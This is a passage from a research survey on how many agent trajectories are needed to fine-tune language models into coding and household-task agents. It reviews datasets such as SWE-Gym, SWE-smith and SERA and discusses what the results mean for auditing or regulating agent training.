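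At 200 trajectories, the reasoning-tuned model's score fell unexpectedly, well below the final model's. Yang and colleagues propose that the 200 trajectories were too alike and that the model memorised them. The final model trained on the same 200 without a similar drop, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning had given it more robust skills. However, they describe only one shuffle of the data, so the drop could be an accident of which trajectories fell into that subset. Repeating the run with a different 200 would take little compute and would settle the question.

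The group also tested the four versions on SWE-bench-Live, which uses recent issues, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. With few trajectories, the reasoning-tuned and final models again did better than the base model, but the base and mid-trained models came close to them as the number of trajectories grew. The group leaves the reason open but suggests that differences between the tasks may explain it. Earlier training in Python repair may help less on problems that are less like it.

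### How much agentic data the model had already seen

The mid-training data included agentic material, although the paper's title describes "agentless" training. About 20 billion of its tokens were synthetic and contained reasoning and agentic patterns. The group repeated this material four times, so the model saw up to 80 billion such tokens out of about 150 billion. The paper's appendix divides the synthetic data into two roughly equal parts, only one of which is agentic.

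| Mid-training data | Distinct tokens | Tokens seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes as single questions and answers | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Sequences of human commits | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Synthetic reasoning about which files to edit | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Simulated agent interactions | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Total | 90 billion | 150 billion |

The simulated interactions make up about 11% of the distinct tokens and 27% of the tokens when repeats are counted. The group made them by giving Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, tools for opening files and searching a project. The model looked through each project for the files that needed changing, and the group kept the attempts that found at least one correct file.

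The editing half of each record is partly artificial. The group had the simulated agent open a wrong file and added a remark that the file did not need changing. It then rewrote the human developer's commits as if the agent had made them, with the commit message as the reasoning and the code change as a call to an editing tool.

These records mostly fit the definition of an agent trajectory, but the simulated agent never ran any code, including tests, because the group had snapshots of the projects but often no working environment to run them in.

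Training sequences were at most 32,000 tokens long, so the 10 billion tokens of simulated interactions fill at least 300,000 sequences. Even if each interaction is counted only once, they contain about 25 times as many tokens as the group's budget for all 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories. The group reports that the final model needed only 100 trajectories, but that figure includes only those added at the end.

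The 20 billion tokens of human commits are a borderline case of agent trajectories. Each record alternates a developer's explanations with code changes, and Yang and colleagues note how closely this resembles the work of an agent. By the definition used for an audit, these records are not agent trajectories, because no model attempted the task. The commits and the simulated interactions, which both have the step-by-step form of agent work, together made up about 40% of what the model saw in mid-training.

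This matters because mid-training seems to have reduced the need for trajectories more than any other stage. The later stages used only single-turn questions and answers, so any difference between the mid-trained model and the final model must come from non-agentic training. That difference was clear with no trajectories and after one gradient step, but it had largely disappeared with 200 trajectories. The final model matched the base model's best result with only 100 trajectories, so the mid-trained model had probably at least matched that result with 200.

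Purely single-turn training therefore saved perhaps 200 trajectories at this level of skill, while mid-training, which included simulated agents, saved several thousand. The paper reports no mid-training run without the simulated agents, so we don't know how much of the larger saving came from them.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) gives some evidence that agentic data in mid-training matters. It uses the same 72-billion-parameter base model as Kimi-Dev but mid-trains it on 73.1 billion tokens, fewer than half as many. Most of these tokens come from pull requests rewritten to keep the issue, the relevant files and the successive edits together in one record. Another 3.1 billion come from real agent runs with working tests, including runs that failed.

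The paper criticises simulated trajectories like Kimi-Dev's because they look like agent work but lack its feedback. The paper's best model resolves 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified and beats the Kimi-Dev recipe when both get the same fine-tuning. But the two recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real agent runs.

A small test in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is cleaner because it changes only the amount of single-turn data. A model fine-tuned only on software agent trajectories resolved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt and 62.8% at least once in four attempts. Adding single-turn pipeline data to the training set raised these figures to 49.9% and 65.2%.

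These gains are in the same direction as Kimi-Dev's but are small, and the first is within the benchmark's standard error. The final training set had 125,000 agentic samples and 389,000 single-turn ones. Single-turn training would add little if the trajectories had already taught most of the same skills, which would also explain why the gaps between Kimi-Dev's versions narrowed as the number of trajectories grew.

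### What a rule that allows coding tools would let through

A tools-only rule would presumably allow a company to train and sell the Kimi-Dev pipeline, in which the model answers questions chosen by a fixed program. The company would lose little performance at first, because the agent made from the same model scores about the same when each gets a single attempt (48.6% against the pipeline's 48.0%).

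The agent's advantage appears over repeated attempts. It resolves 74.0% of issues at least once in ten attempts, while the pipeline needs 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. On problems like the SymPy bug, which the pipeline got wrong in all 40 attempts, running the code and reading the result may be the only way to succeed. Developers therefore have a reason to fine-tune the model into an agent, which took between several minutes and two hours, according to Yang and colleagues. Such brief fine-tuning would surely count as a modest modification under Aguirre's test for a passive system.

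An inspector could check mid-training data as well as fine-tuning data. That would work for Kimi-Dev, since 10 billion tokens of tool calls are hard to miss. Strict enforcement would remove the tool calls but leave the code changes written as questions and answers, the reasoning about which files to edit, and the commit histories of human developers. These are ordinary training data for a coding assistant, and a regulator could hardly forbid them while allowing coding assistants.

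The most informative experiment for judging the rule would test whether a model trained only on that remainder still becomes an agent after 100 trajectories. If it did, a rule that allows developers to build good coding tools would also allow them to build most of what a coding agent needs. If it needed thousands, auditors checking every training stage would have a much larger amount of trajectory data to look for.

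Moonshot AI released the Kimi-Dev model openly, and the SWE-smith trajectories are public, so someone else could download both and do the last stage of training. An inspector who examined only Moonshot AI's data would then not see the 100 trajectories.

Most of software repair consists of two single-turn skills, finding the right file and writing the right edit. Yang and colleagues leave other fields to future work. Running an office may involve fewer skills that a model can practise one question at a time. If so, single-turn training would help less in training a general agent.

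## SWE-Gym and SERA: from 491 coding trajectories to tens of thousands

LIMI and Kimi-Dev started from models that already had extensive relevant training. Several other groups have started from ordinary open models, mostly with 32 billion parameters, and trained them on hundreds and then thousands of coding trajectories. Their experiments are the best record of how the resolve rate grows with the number of trajectories.

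### SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories

In December 2024 the best software agents ran on proprietary models, and open models had almost no trajectories to learn from. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) introduced the first public training environment made of real software issues. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, each with a working installation of the project and tests that check the fix. Setting up the installations took about 200 hours of manual work.

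SWE-Gym ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its tasks in OpenHands, a scaffold that gives a model a command line and a file editor. Of roughly 6,000 attempts, 491 passed the tests and became the training data. These trajectories average about 19,000 tokens each, or about 9 million in total. The computing budget limited how many were collected, since plenty of tasks remained.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model from Alibaba. On SWE-bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, the 14-billion model from 4.0% to 16.4%, and the 7-billion model from 1.8% to 10.6%. These scores are now outdated, but they show how much a few hundred trajectories improved models with little agentic training.

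Part of the gain came from fewer loops and fewer attempts that left the code unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated the same action at least three times in a row on 39.6% of the issues before fine-tuning and on 21.0% afterwards. The share of its attempts that ended without any change to the code fell from 45.8% to 33.8%.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that the larger model could already fix more bugs than its OpenHands score reflected. Moatless Tools is a scaffold that takes a model through fixed stages, much like the pipeline in Kimi-Dev. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, the 32-billion-parameter model resolved 19.0% in Moatless Tools and 3.0% in OpenHands without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 491 trajectories raised its OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untuned model's score in Moatless Tools. Much of the trajectories' effect was therefore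 probably to elicit an existing ability in a freer setting.

To measure the effect of quantity, Pan and colleagues also trained on random samples of 25% and 50% of the 491 trajectories. The resolve rate rose with each increase, most clearly for the 32-billion-parameter model, and had not leveled off at the full 491. They concluded that more attempts at the same tasks would raise it further.

However, the extra attempts had to come from a stronger model. When the group added 868 successful trajectories from its own fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model to the training set, the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

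### SWE-smith and the manufacture of bugs

Real issues with good tests are scarce and slow to prepare. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *SWE-smith* by breaking working code on purpose. Moonshot AI used their dataset for the last stage of the Kimi-Dev experiment.

The process starts with a project whose tests mostly pass. An agent installs it and runs the tests, and a person spends about seven minutes checking the installation instructions. Four methods then produce candidate bugs:

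- A language model rewrites a function, either with an instruction to introduce a mistake or from the function's description alone, in which case any mistakes are accidental.
- An ordinary program alters the structure of the code, for example by deleting a condition or swapping an operator.
- A language model undoes an old pull request in the current version of the project.
- Software combines several small bugs from the same file or module into a harder one.

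Software then applies each candidate to the project, reruns the tests, and keeps the candidate only if a test that used to pass now fails. About half the candidates met this condition. A language model then uses the bug and the test output to write a report in the style of a GitHub issue. The group made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the trajectories by trying to fix the bugs. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Training on repeated solutions to easy tasks had made models worse, so the group kept at most three trajectories per task, which left 5,016. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

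The group also trained the same model on 500 trajectories, using GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers. It resolved 28.2%, improving nearly two thirds as much as it had with ten times as many trajectories from a better teacher. That was about eight points higher than the result from a similar number of SWE-Gym trajectories.

The variety of projects may explain some of that difference. In a separate test, the group trained models on 700 trajectories drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, and the resolve rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. SWE-Gym had 11 projects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) also criticises this limit and presents a much larger set of real issues. To make manufactured bugs more realistic, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to insert them by showing it real fixes in reverse.

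### More real issues, and projects that never existed

R2E-Gym, another dataset from 2025, builds its tasks from a project's commits, so it doesn't need human-written issues or tests. It has 3,321 trajectories, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 34.4% after training on them.

*Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected real issues on a larger scale. Of 146,568 pull requests, it kept only those whose project installed automatically and whose tests confirmed the fix, which left 10,169 tasks from 2,531 projects. Several proprietary models attempted these tasks in OpenHands and produced 8,209 usable successful trajectories. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 38.0% when trained on all of them, and its score had kept rising as data was added, with no sign of saturation at 8,209.

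Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, used no existing code. In their system, SWE-Playground, a language model proposes a new software project and divides it into tasks. For each task, an agent writes strict tests, and then an agent writes the code. The researchers also inserted bugs into the finished projects and added tasks that required reproducing a bug in a test or rebuilding a whole library. They collected 704 trajectories from 28 projects.

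SWE-Playground came close to R2E-Gym's results with about a fifth of the trajectories. Its 32-billion-parameter model resolved 31.2% of tasks against R2E-Gym's 34.4%, and its 7-billion-parameter model resolved 17.0% against 19.0%. But SWE-Playground's trajectories are longer, averaging 39,121 tokens against 13,795, so its total of 27.5 million tokens is about 60% of R2E-Gym's 45.8 million. Comparing trajectory counts therefore overstates the difference in data, and LIMI's comparison with larger datasets has the same weakness.

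| Training set | Trajectories for the 32-billion model | Resolve rate, 7 billion | Resolve rate, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 10.6% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 17.0% | 31.2% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 19.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 15.2% (about 2,000 trajectories) | 40.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | 8,209 | not trained | 38.0% |

All the models in this table started as Qwen2.5-Coder, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The resolve rate generally rises with the number of trajectories, but SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories led to a slightly higher rate than Skywork-SWE's 8,209. The reason is unclear, because SWE-smith tested its model in SWE-Agent while the others used OpenHands, and the teacher models also differed.

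The kind of trajectory also matters. SWE-Playground's 7-billion-parameter model resolved 11.0% after training on 213 bug-fixing trajectories. Adding 280 trajectories of general project work did not change the score, but adding another 211 about reproducing bugs and rebuilding libraries raised it to 17.0%.

These datasets teach a fairly narrow skill. Zhu and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter models on SWT-Bench, where a model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. The untrained model succeeded on 9.4% of the tasks. After training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym it succeeded on only 3.3%, although both datasets had made it much better at fixing bugs. After training on SWE-smith it succeeded on 13.8%, and after SWE-Playground on 18.1%. The table therefore counts the trajectories used to train specialists, and an equally capable general agent would presumably need more trajectories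 covering more kinds of work.

### How SERA makes trajectories without tests

All the datasets above depend on tests to confirm that an attempt succeeded. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, dropped the tests. They worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, with a small team and 32 graphics processors, and wanted a method that would run on any codebase. It has four steps:

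1. Software picks a function at random from a working project and tells a strong "teacher" model that there is a bug connected with it. The type of bug comes from a list of 51. The prompt is deliberately vague and the bug may not exist, so the teacher often ends up tidying or restructuring the code. This open-ended run produces a trajectory and a patch.
2. The teacher reads its own trajectory and writes a synthetic pull request that describes the change.
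3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only that description and tries to reproduce the change. This repeat run produces a new trajectory and a new patch.
4. Software compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison uses a measure called line-level recall. If P₁ is the set of changed lines in the open-ended run's patch and P₂ the set in the repeat run's patch, then

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

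The score r is the fraction of the original change that the repeat run reproduced. If the original patch changed ten lines and the repeat patch contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified when r is 1, soft-verified when r is between 0 and 1, and unverified when r is 0. The trajectory from the open-ended run has no earlier patch to match, so it is always unverified, but it can also serve as training data.

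In the second step, the teacher also sees a pull request from SWE-bench Verified as an example of the format. Shen and colleagues state that their training data contains no information about the benchmark's bugs. The example probably does little harm, but it is an avoidable link between the training data and the test.

The group applied the method to 121 of SWE-smith's 128 projects and generated more than 200,000 trajectories. The teacher was usually GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of the two models that GAIR had fine-tuned for LIMI.

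### SERA's scores on Qwen 3-32B

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B, a newer Alibaba model, and tested it with a context of 32,000 tokens (the amount of text it can take into account at once), which is short for this work. Before fine-tuning, it resolved 24.4% of tasks, more than three times the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in SWE-Gym's tests. They had chosen it partly for its better tool calling, so it already had some agentic skill.

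The model resolved 25.3% of tasks after training on 4,776 SWE-smith trajectories and 30.0% after training on the same number of SERA trajectories from the same teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the group's experiments, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe was typically 1.2 points, so SWE-smith's 0.9-point gain could be noise, but SERA's lead over SWE-smith is probably real.

SWE-smith's data worked better on the older model it was designed around. A Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, trained on that data, reached 32.6% in the same short context. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's designers unintentionally tuned the method to the Qwen 2.5 family.

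The choice of teacher made an even larger difference. With 4,933 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen 3-32B resolved 38.5%, although GLM-4.5-Air is about as good at SWE-bench as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GLM-4.5-Air's longer written reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning from 4,200 of its trajectories, leaving only the tool calls, the resolve rate dropped from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

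The full SERA model trained on 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6, a stronger teacher, and resolved 49.5%. GLM-4.6 itself resolves 60.8% under the same conditions.

### The cost law and its smallest samples

The group also trained Qwen 3-32B on seven amounts of data from GLM-4.5-Air, with three runs for each. The costs below cover generating the trajectories and training on them, assuming the developer runs the teacher on processors rented at $2 an hour. The gains are relative to the untrained model's 24.4%.

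| Trajectories | Mean resolve rate | Standard deviation | Gain in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | 0.8 | 9.1 | $75 |
| 750 | 36.4% | 1.3 | 12.0 | $140 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | 1.2 | 14.5 | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | 1.6 | 15.3 | $560 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | 3.6 | 17.4 | $784 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | 1.2 | 19.6 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | 0.7 | 22.2 | $2,987 |

The first 400 trajectories produced about 40% of the gain from 16,000. Those 400 contain at most 13 million tokens, because the group truncated each one at the context length.

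Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to these results:

y = c − a·x^(−b)

Here y is the resolve rate in percent and x is the total cost in thousands of dollars. The resolve rate approaches the ceiling c as spending grows. The gap below that ceiling is a after spending $1,000, and b sets how fast the gap closes. Every trajectory costs the same, about 19 cents, so x is also proportional to the number of trajectories.

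The paper puts c at about 70% and gives no values for a or b. The first and last rows of the table imply that a is about 27 and b about 0.12. With those values, each doubling of the data closes about 8% of the remaining gap. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 trajectories would then add about two points.

The law predicts that matching GLM-4.5-Air's own score of 50.5% would cost about $19,000, or roughly 100,000 trajectories. That is far outside the measured range, and Shen and colleagues call the ceiling in particular uncertain.

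SERA also uses the law to claim that it matches SWE-smith's performance at 1/57 of the cost. This compares about $60 spent on Qwen 3-32B with $3,395 spent on a Qwen 2.5 model. Qwen 3-32B resolves nearly a quarter of the issues before any fine-tuning, so part of the saving comes from the starting model.

### Unverified trajectories worked as well

To test how much checking mattered, Shen and colleagues trained separate models on trajectories filtered at different thresholds of line-level recall, from 1 down to 0, which excludes nothing. They repeated this at several dataset sizes, up to 7,400 trajectories. The models all scored about the same, as did models trained on trajectories from the open-ended runs. They suggest that even a wrong attempt shows how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit.

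The evidence that verification makes no difference is fairly weak. The test gave p = 0.066, just short of significance, and with three runs per condition it could easily miss a gap of a point or two. The group also warns that correct code may start to matter once a model has learned the basic skills. Still, any effect of verification at this scale is small compared with that of the teacher or the written reasoning.

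SERA's method removes an obstacle that an auditor might have counted on, the work of preparing tasks and tests. SWE-Gym's tasks took 200 hours of manual preparation, and even SWE-smith needs projects with good tests. With SERA, a developer needs only some code and access to a capable teacher model, and can make 400 useful trajectories and train on them for the price of a restaurant meal.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of trajectory. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, training on single-pull-request trajectories made GLM-4.6 much worse. GLM-4.6 was a much stronger starting model, so poor examples could lower its performance more.

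### Eight thousand trajectories from one codebase

A company that wants an agent for its own software may care little about the agent's average performance across many projects. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified, using 8,000 trajectories generated from that project. They compared each model with the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, on issues from its project.

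| Project | Issues in the benchmark | Specialised model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| SymPy | 75 | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1% | 43.5% |

The specialised model matched its teacher on Django and SymPy but fell short on Sphinx. On Django, even 16,000 trajectories from other projects were not enough to match the teacher. On SymPy, the benefit of specialising is doubtful, because training on 10,000 general trajectories also matched the teacher's score of 48.9%.

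Shen and colleagues list the specialised models' match with the teacher among their low-confidence findings because the error bars overlap. The match also disappears when the context is extended to 64,000 tokens, where the teacher leads by 2 points on Django, 8 on SymPy and 13 on Sphinx. The specialised models had trained on only 32,000 tokens at a time, which probably explains much of this gap. All three projects are public, and Qwen 3 had very likely seen their code in pretraining. The method might do better or worse on private code, which the group could not test.

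SWE-smith found a similar effect with far less data. Further training its finished 32-billion-parameter model on 700 SymPy trajectories raised the score on recent SymPy issues from 33.3% to 42.4%. There were only 22 such issues, so the gain amounts to two more fixes.

### Whether a few dozen could be enough

SWE-Gym trained its 32-billion-parameter model on as few as 73 trajectories, slightly fewer than LIMI's 78. It kept one solution per task from the 491, which left 294, and took a quarter of those. The paper shows the resulting score only on a graph, but reports that the model trained on all 491 scored highest and attributes this to the larger number of trajectories. SWE-Gym also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 36 of its own successful trajectories in Moatless Tools. That model resolved 7.0% of SWE-bench Lite before training, 9.0% after 36 trajectories, 9.7% after 62,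 7.7% after 82 and 9.3% after 172. The largest of these gains is eight issues out of 300. Trajectories that a weak model wrote itself are a poor source of new skill, so a few dozen from a strong teacher might have done more.

SERA's cost law gives a rough estimate for a better starting model. Extrapolated down to 78 trajectories, it predicts a resolve rate of about 25 or 26%, barely above the 24.4% the model scores before training. But the law must fail somewhere below 400 trajectories, because its curve falls without limit as the number of trajectories approaches zero. It would miss any quick early gain from the first few dozen trajectories, which might come as a model learns the format of the tools and stops repeating itself.

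Performance was still rising at hundreds or thousands of trajectories for each of these starting models, which does not fit LIMI's claim that autonomy comes from careful selection rather than abundance. Selection did matter, since the teacher, the written reasoning and the variety of projects each changed the score by several points at the same number of trajectories. But extra trajectories still raised the score after the groups had settled these choices.

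These results also make trajectory data hard to regulate, because the amount that is enough depends heavily on the level of skill a rule is meant to prevent. Qwen 3-32B resolved a quarter of the bugs before training. When it was trained on GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories, 400 were enough to reach one third and 7,400 to reach 44%, and the scaling law predicts that 50.5% would take about 100,000. A regulator concerned only with agents near the teacher's level could look for large datasets, but one who wanted to prevent an agent that fixes a third of its bugs would have to find sets of 400 trajectories.

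## Small models taught from 98 to 2,000 demonstrations

Most of the coding models described so far had 32 billion parameters, and the newer ones could fix some bugs before any training on trajectories. Smaller models start with much less skill, and many cannot write a command that software can run. A benchmark score combines whether a model has learned the format for actions with whether it can finish a task, and experiments on smaller models help to separate the two.

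### FireAct's 500 trajectories

In 2023 most language agents were commercial models prompted with a few worked examples. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) argued for fine-tuning instead. They gave GPT-4 a Google search tool and questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires several steps of search and reasoning. GPT-4 wrote out a thought, issued a search, read the result and repeated this until it could answer. The researchers kept 500 successful trajectories and fine-tuned several weaker models on them.

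Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, answered 14.8% of 500 test questions exactly right with worked examples in its prompt, and 26.2% after fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, and GPT-3.5 from 31.4% to 39.2%. GPT-4 scored 42.0% with the same method. The standard errors are about two points, so the gains are unlikely to be noise. The 77% improvement that the abstract gives for the 7-billion model is relative, and the model still missed almost three questions in four.

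The group also compared training sets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 trajectories. GPT-3.5 scored about 35% with 100 and improved little with more than 200. The Llama models could not learn even the format of thoughts and searches from 100 or 200. They began to score at 500, and most improved again at 1,000. Llama-2-13B needed 1,000 trajectories to match GPT-3.5's score with 100.

A sudden start like this makes sense if the model must get the format right before anything else can work. When a search request is malformed, the software cannot run it, and the model gets no credit even if its search terms were good. Its score can stay near zero while it improves, then jump once most of its requests are valid.

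GPT-3.5, at least, learned more than a format from the 500 trajectories. In one test, the search tool had a 50% chance of returning an irrelevant result. The prompted model's score fell from 31.4% to 22.6%, but the fine-tuned model's score fell only from 39.2% to 37.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's trajectories already included unhelpful searches and successful responses to them.

The skill did not carry over to every kind of question. The Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, when also given worked examples, scored 35.2% on Bamboogle, a set of similar questions, compared with 11.2% for the original model with examples. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, it scored 52.0%, below the original's 59.0%.

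*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) used the same method with trajectories from ChatGPT. On HotpotQA, a model fine-tuned on 162 trajectories scored 27.8%, compared with about 32% for prompting. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning on 283 trajectories was enough to beat prompting.

All these tasks are short. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 took about three rounds of thought and search per question, whereas a software agent may take dozens of steps to fix one bug.

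### Held-out loss on coding trajectories

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied how the quantity and quality of coding trajectories affect the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the smallest of the three models in the SWE-Gym experiments. The trajectories came from a set of 67,074, of which 48% were successful. The successful ones average 64 model turns and about 47,000 tokens, so 2,000 of them contain roughly 94 million tokens. Han capped training sequences at 32,768 tokens, so the model probably never saw the end of many trajectories.

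Han trained with LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. LoRA may understate how much a model can learn from the data. In FireAct, Llama-2-7B scored 26.2% with LoRA and 30.2% with full fine-tuning on the same 500 trajectories.

Han did not run the trained models as agents. The main measure is the cross-entropy loss on trajectories held out from training. The model reads everything that comes before a token written by the original agent and assigns a probability p to that token. The loss over N such tokens is

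L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. The untrained model's loss of 0.910 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.387 corresponds to about 68%.

Han also scored every successful trajectory for efficiency and style. Efficient trajectories had few repeated errors and few steps for their task. Trajectories with good style had varied actions and used what the environment returned. Han trained some models on the highest-scoring trajectories and others on a random sample, then tested them on 200 held-out trajectories with top scores and another 200 drawn at random from the rest.

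| Training set | Loss on top-scoring test trajectories | Loss on random test trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.966 |
| 500 random | 0.474 | 0.488 |
| 500 top-scoring | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| 1,000 random | 0.414 | 0.427 |
| 1,000 top-scoring | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| 2,000 random | 0.387 | 0.394 |
| 2,000 top-scoring | 0.373 | 0.394 |

On the top-scoring test set, doubling the random sample from 500 to 1,000 trajectories lowered the loss by 12.6%, and doubling it again to 2,000 lowered it by 6.5%. Selecting the best trajectories instead of sampling at random lowered the loss by less than 1% at 500 and 1,000, and by 3.6% at 2,000. Han concludes that quantity matters far more than selection at these sizes, contrary to LIMI's claim, but that selection may start to matter as the dataset grows.

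The right-hand column casts doubt on the second conclusion. On random test trajectories, selection made no difference even with 2,000 demonstrations. Han used the same score to choose both the training data and the top-scoring test set, so the selected data may only have made the model better at predicting high-scoring trajectories. On the lowest-scoring test trajectories, the model trained on selected data did slightly worse than the one trained on the random sample (0.427 against 0.419). Excluding failed attempts didn't help either, which is consistent with SERA's finding that unverified trajectories worked as well as verified ones.

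Part of the benefit of more data may have come from longer training. Han passed over each training set twice in batches of eight, so the model got 125 updates from 500 trajectories and 500 updates from 2,000.

### Why Han measured loss, and what it leaves unproved

Han used loss mainly because 7-billion-parameter models resolve only about 1% of issues. Detecting a one-point improvement would take more than 3,000 issues per model, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Han adds that the choice of scaffold affects resolve rates enough to hide small differences between training sets.

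The 1% figure, from Pan and colleagues, is the model's score on SWE-bench Lite before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 491 SWE-Gym trajectories, the model resolved about 10% of the issues in both Lite and Verified. A rise of that size is easy to detect with 500 issues. Resolve rates would have been too coarse to compare selection methods, but they might have shown whether 2,000 trajectories make a better agent than 500.

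A low loss shows that a model can predict the next words of an agent that is already on a reasonable path. When the model acts for itself, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, including bad ones. To check loss as a measure, Han had four of the models write a first action for each of 100 issues. Models with lower loss wrote text that overlapped more with the original agent's, but the check covered only four models and again measured resemblance to the original agent. None of the 16 fine-tuned models attempted a whole task, so the experiment doesn't show how many trajectories this model would need to become a working agent.

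With training, the style of the model's first outputs did become more like an agent's. Before training, it responded to an issue with a report divided by headings. After 500 trajectories, it began by saying it would first understand the problem. Structured editing or shell commands appeared in under 1% of outputs after 1,000 trajectories and in 33–36% after 2,000.

This may not be a real threshold, because Han cut off each output at 300 tokens. In the smaller training runs, the model used all 300 on introductory prose and might have issued a command soon afterwards.

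Han's setup expected tool calls in a fixed JSON format, but none of the 16 models ever produced a well-formed call. Han attributes this to the training data, where such calls made up at most 3% of the agent's turns and the rest were mostly shell commands and edits. Han suggests adding examples of the format or using software that restricts the model to valid output.

### Household tasks from 42 demonstrations and from 3,553

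Success is easier to measure for a small model on ALFWorld, a benchmark that is a text game about housework. The player gets a goal, such as putting a heated cup on a table, and a description of a room, then types commands such as "go to microwave 1" and reads what happens. The game has six kinds of task, and the hardest test is a set of 134 "unseen" tasks from outside the training distribution.

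Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on expert demonstrations of the game. Later papers call the system LM-BUTLER. It completed 40% of the unseen tasks after training on 42 demonstrations, seven for each kind of task, and 95% after training on all 3,553.

Micheli and Fleuret then let the model trained on 42 demonstrations practise. In each of 20 rounds it made 400 attempts and trained on the successful ones, which raised its success rate to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% without practice would have taken about 168 expert demonstrations. By that estimate, practice replaced about 126 demonstrations, which a count of the collected data would miss.

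Part of the skill depended on the game's wording of its goals. When people phrased the goals in their own words, the success rate of the model trained on all 3,553 demonstrations fell from 95% to 57%.

### Three ways to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model

Gan (2026), in *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, used the same game to test how the form of the demonstrations changes what a model learns from them. The teacher was DeepSeek-v4-pro, which completed 118 of the 134 unseen tasks (88.1%). The student was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Gan collected sets of 98, 200, 404 and 808 successful demonstrations, each with about 17 to 19 decisions, and trained the student on three kinds of target:

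- **Reasoning and action.** The student learns to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning and then its command.
- **Action only.** The student learns to reproduce just the command.
- **Stage and action.** The student writes a one-word label for the current stage of the task (locate, transform or deliver) and then the command. A program with hand-written rules adds the labels to the demonstrations.

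The reasoning-trained student wrote its output freely, and software tried to find a command in it. For the other two students, software calculated the probability the student assigned to each command the game allowed at that step, then executed the most probable one. Gan also ran the reasoning-trained student this way, letting it write its reasoning before software scored the commands. The table gives success rates on the unseen tasks, averaged over three training runs.

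| Training target and method of acting | 98 | 200 | 404 | 808 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and action, written freely | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning and action, chosen from the list | 1.5% | 30.8% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Action only, chosen from the list | 42.5% | 48.0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| Stage and action, chosen from the list | 48.0% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

The same 404 demonstrations gave a success rate of 5.0% or 72.4%, depending on the target and how the student acted. With 98 demonstrations, the student that wrote freely failed every task, and about 99% of its outputs contained no command the software could recognise.

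The stage label helped most at 200 demonstrations, where it added almost 20 points. Gan traced part of this gain to the moment after the student picks up an object. In heating tasks, the student with stage labels went on to the microwave in 56 of 58 cases, while the action-only student did so in 32 of 56 and otherwise tended to keep searching. With 404 or more demonstrations, the action-only student caught up. Adding stage labels to 200 demonstrations helped nearly as much as collecting another 200, so a count of trajectories can mislead an auditor when someone has added information to them.

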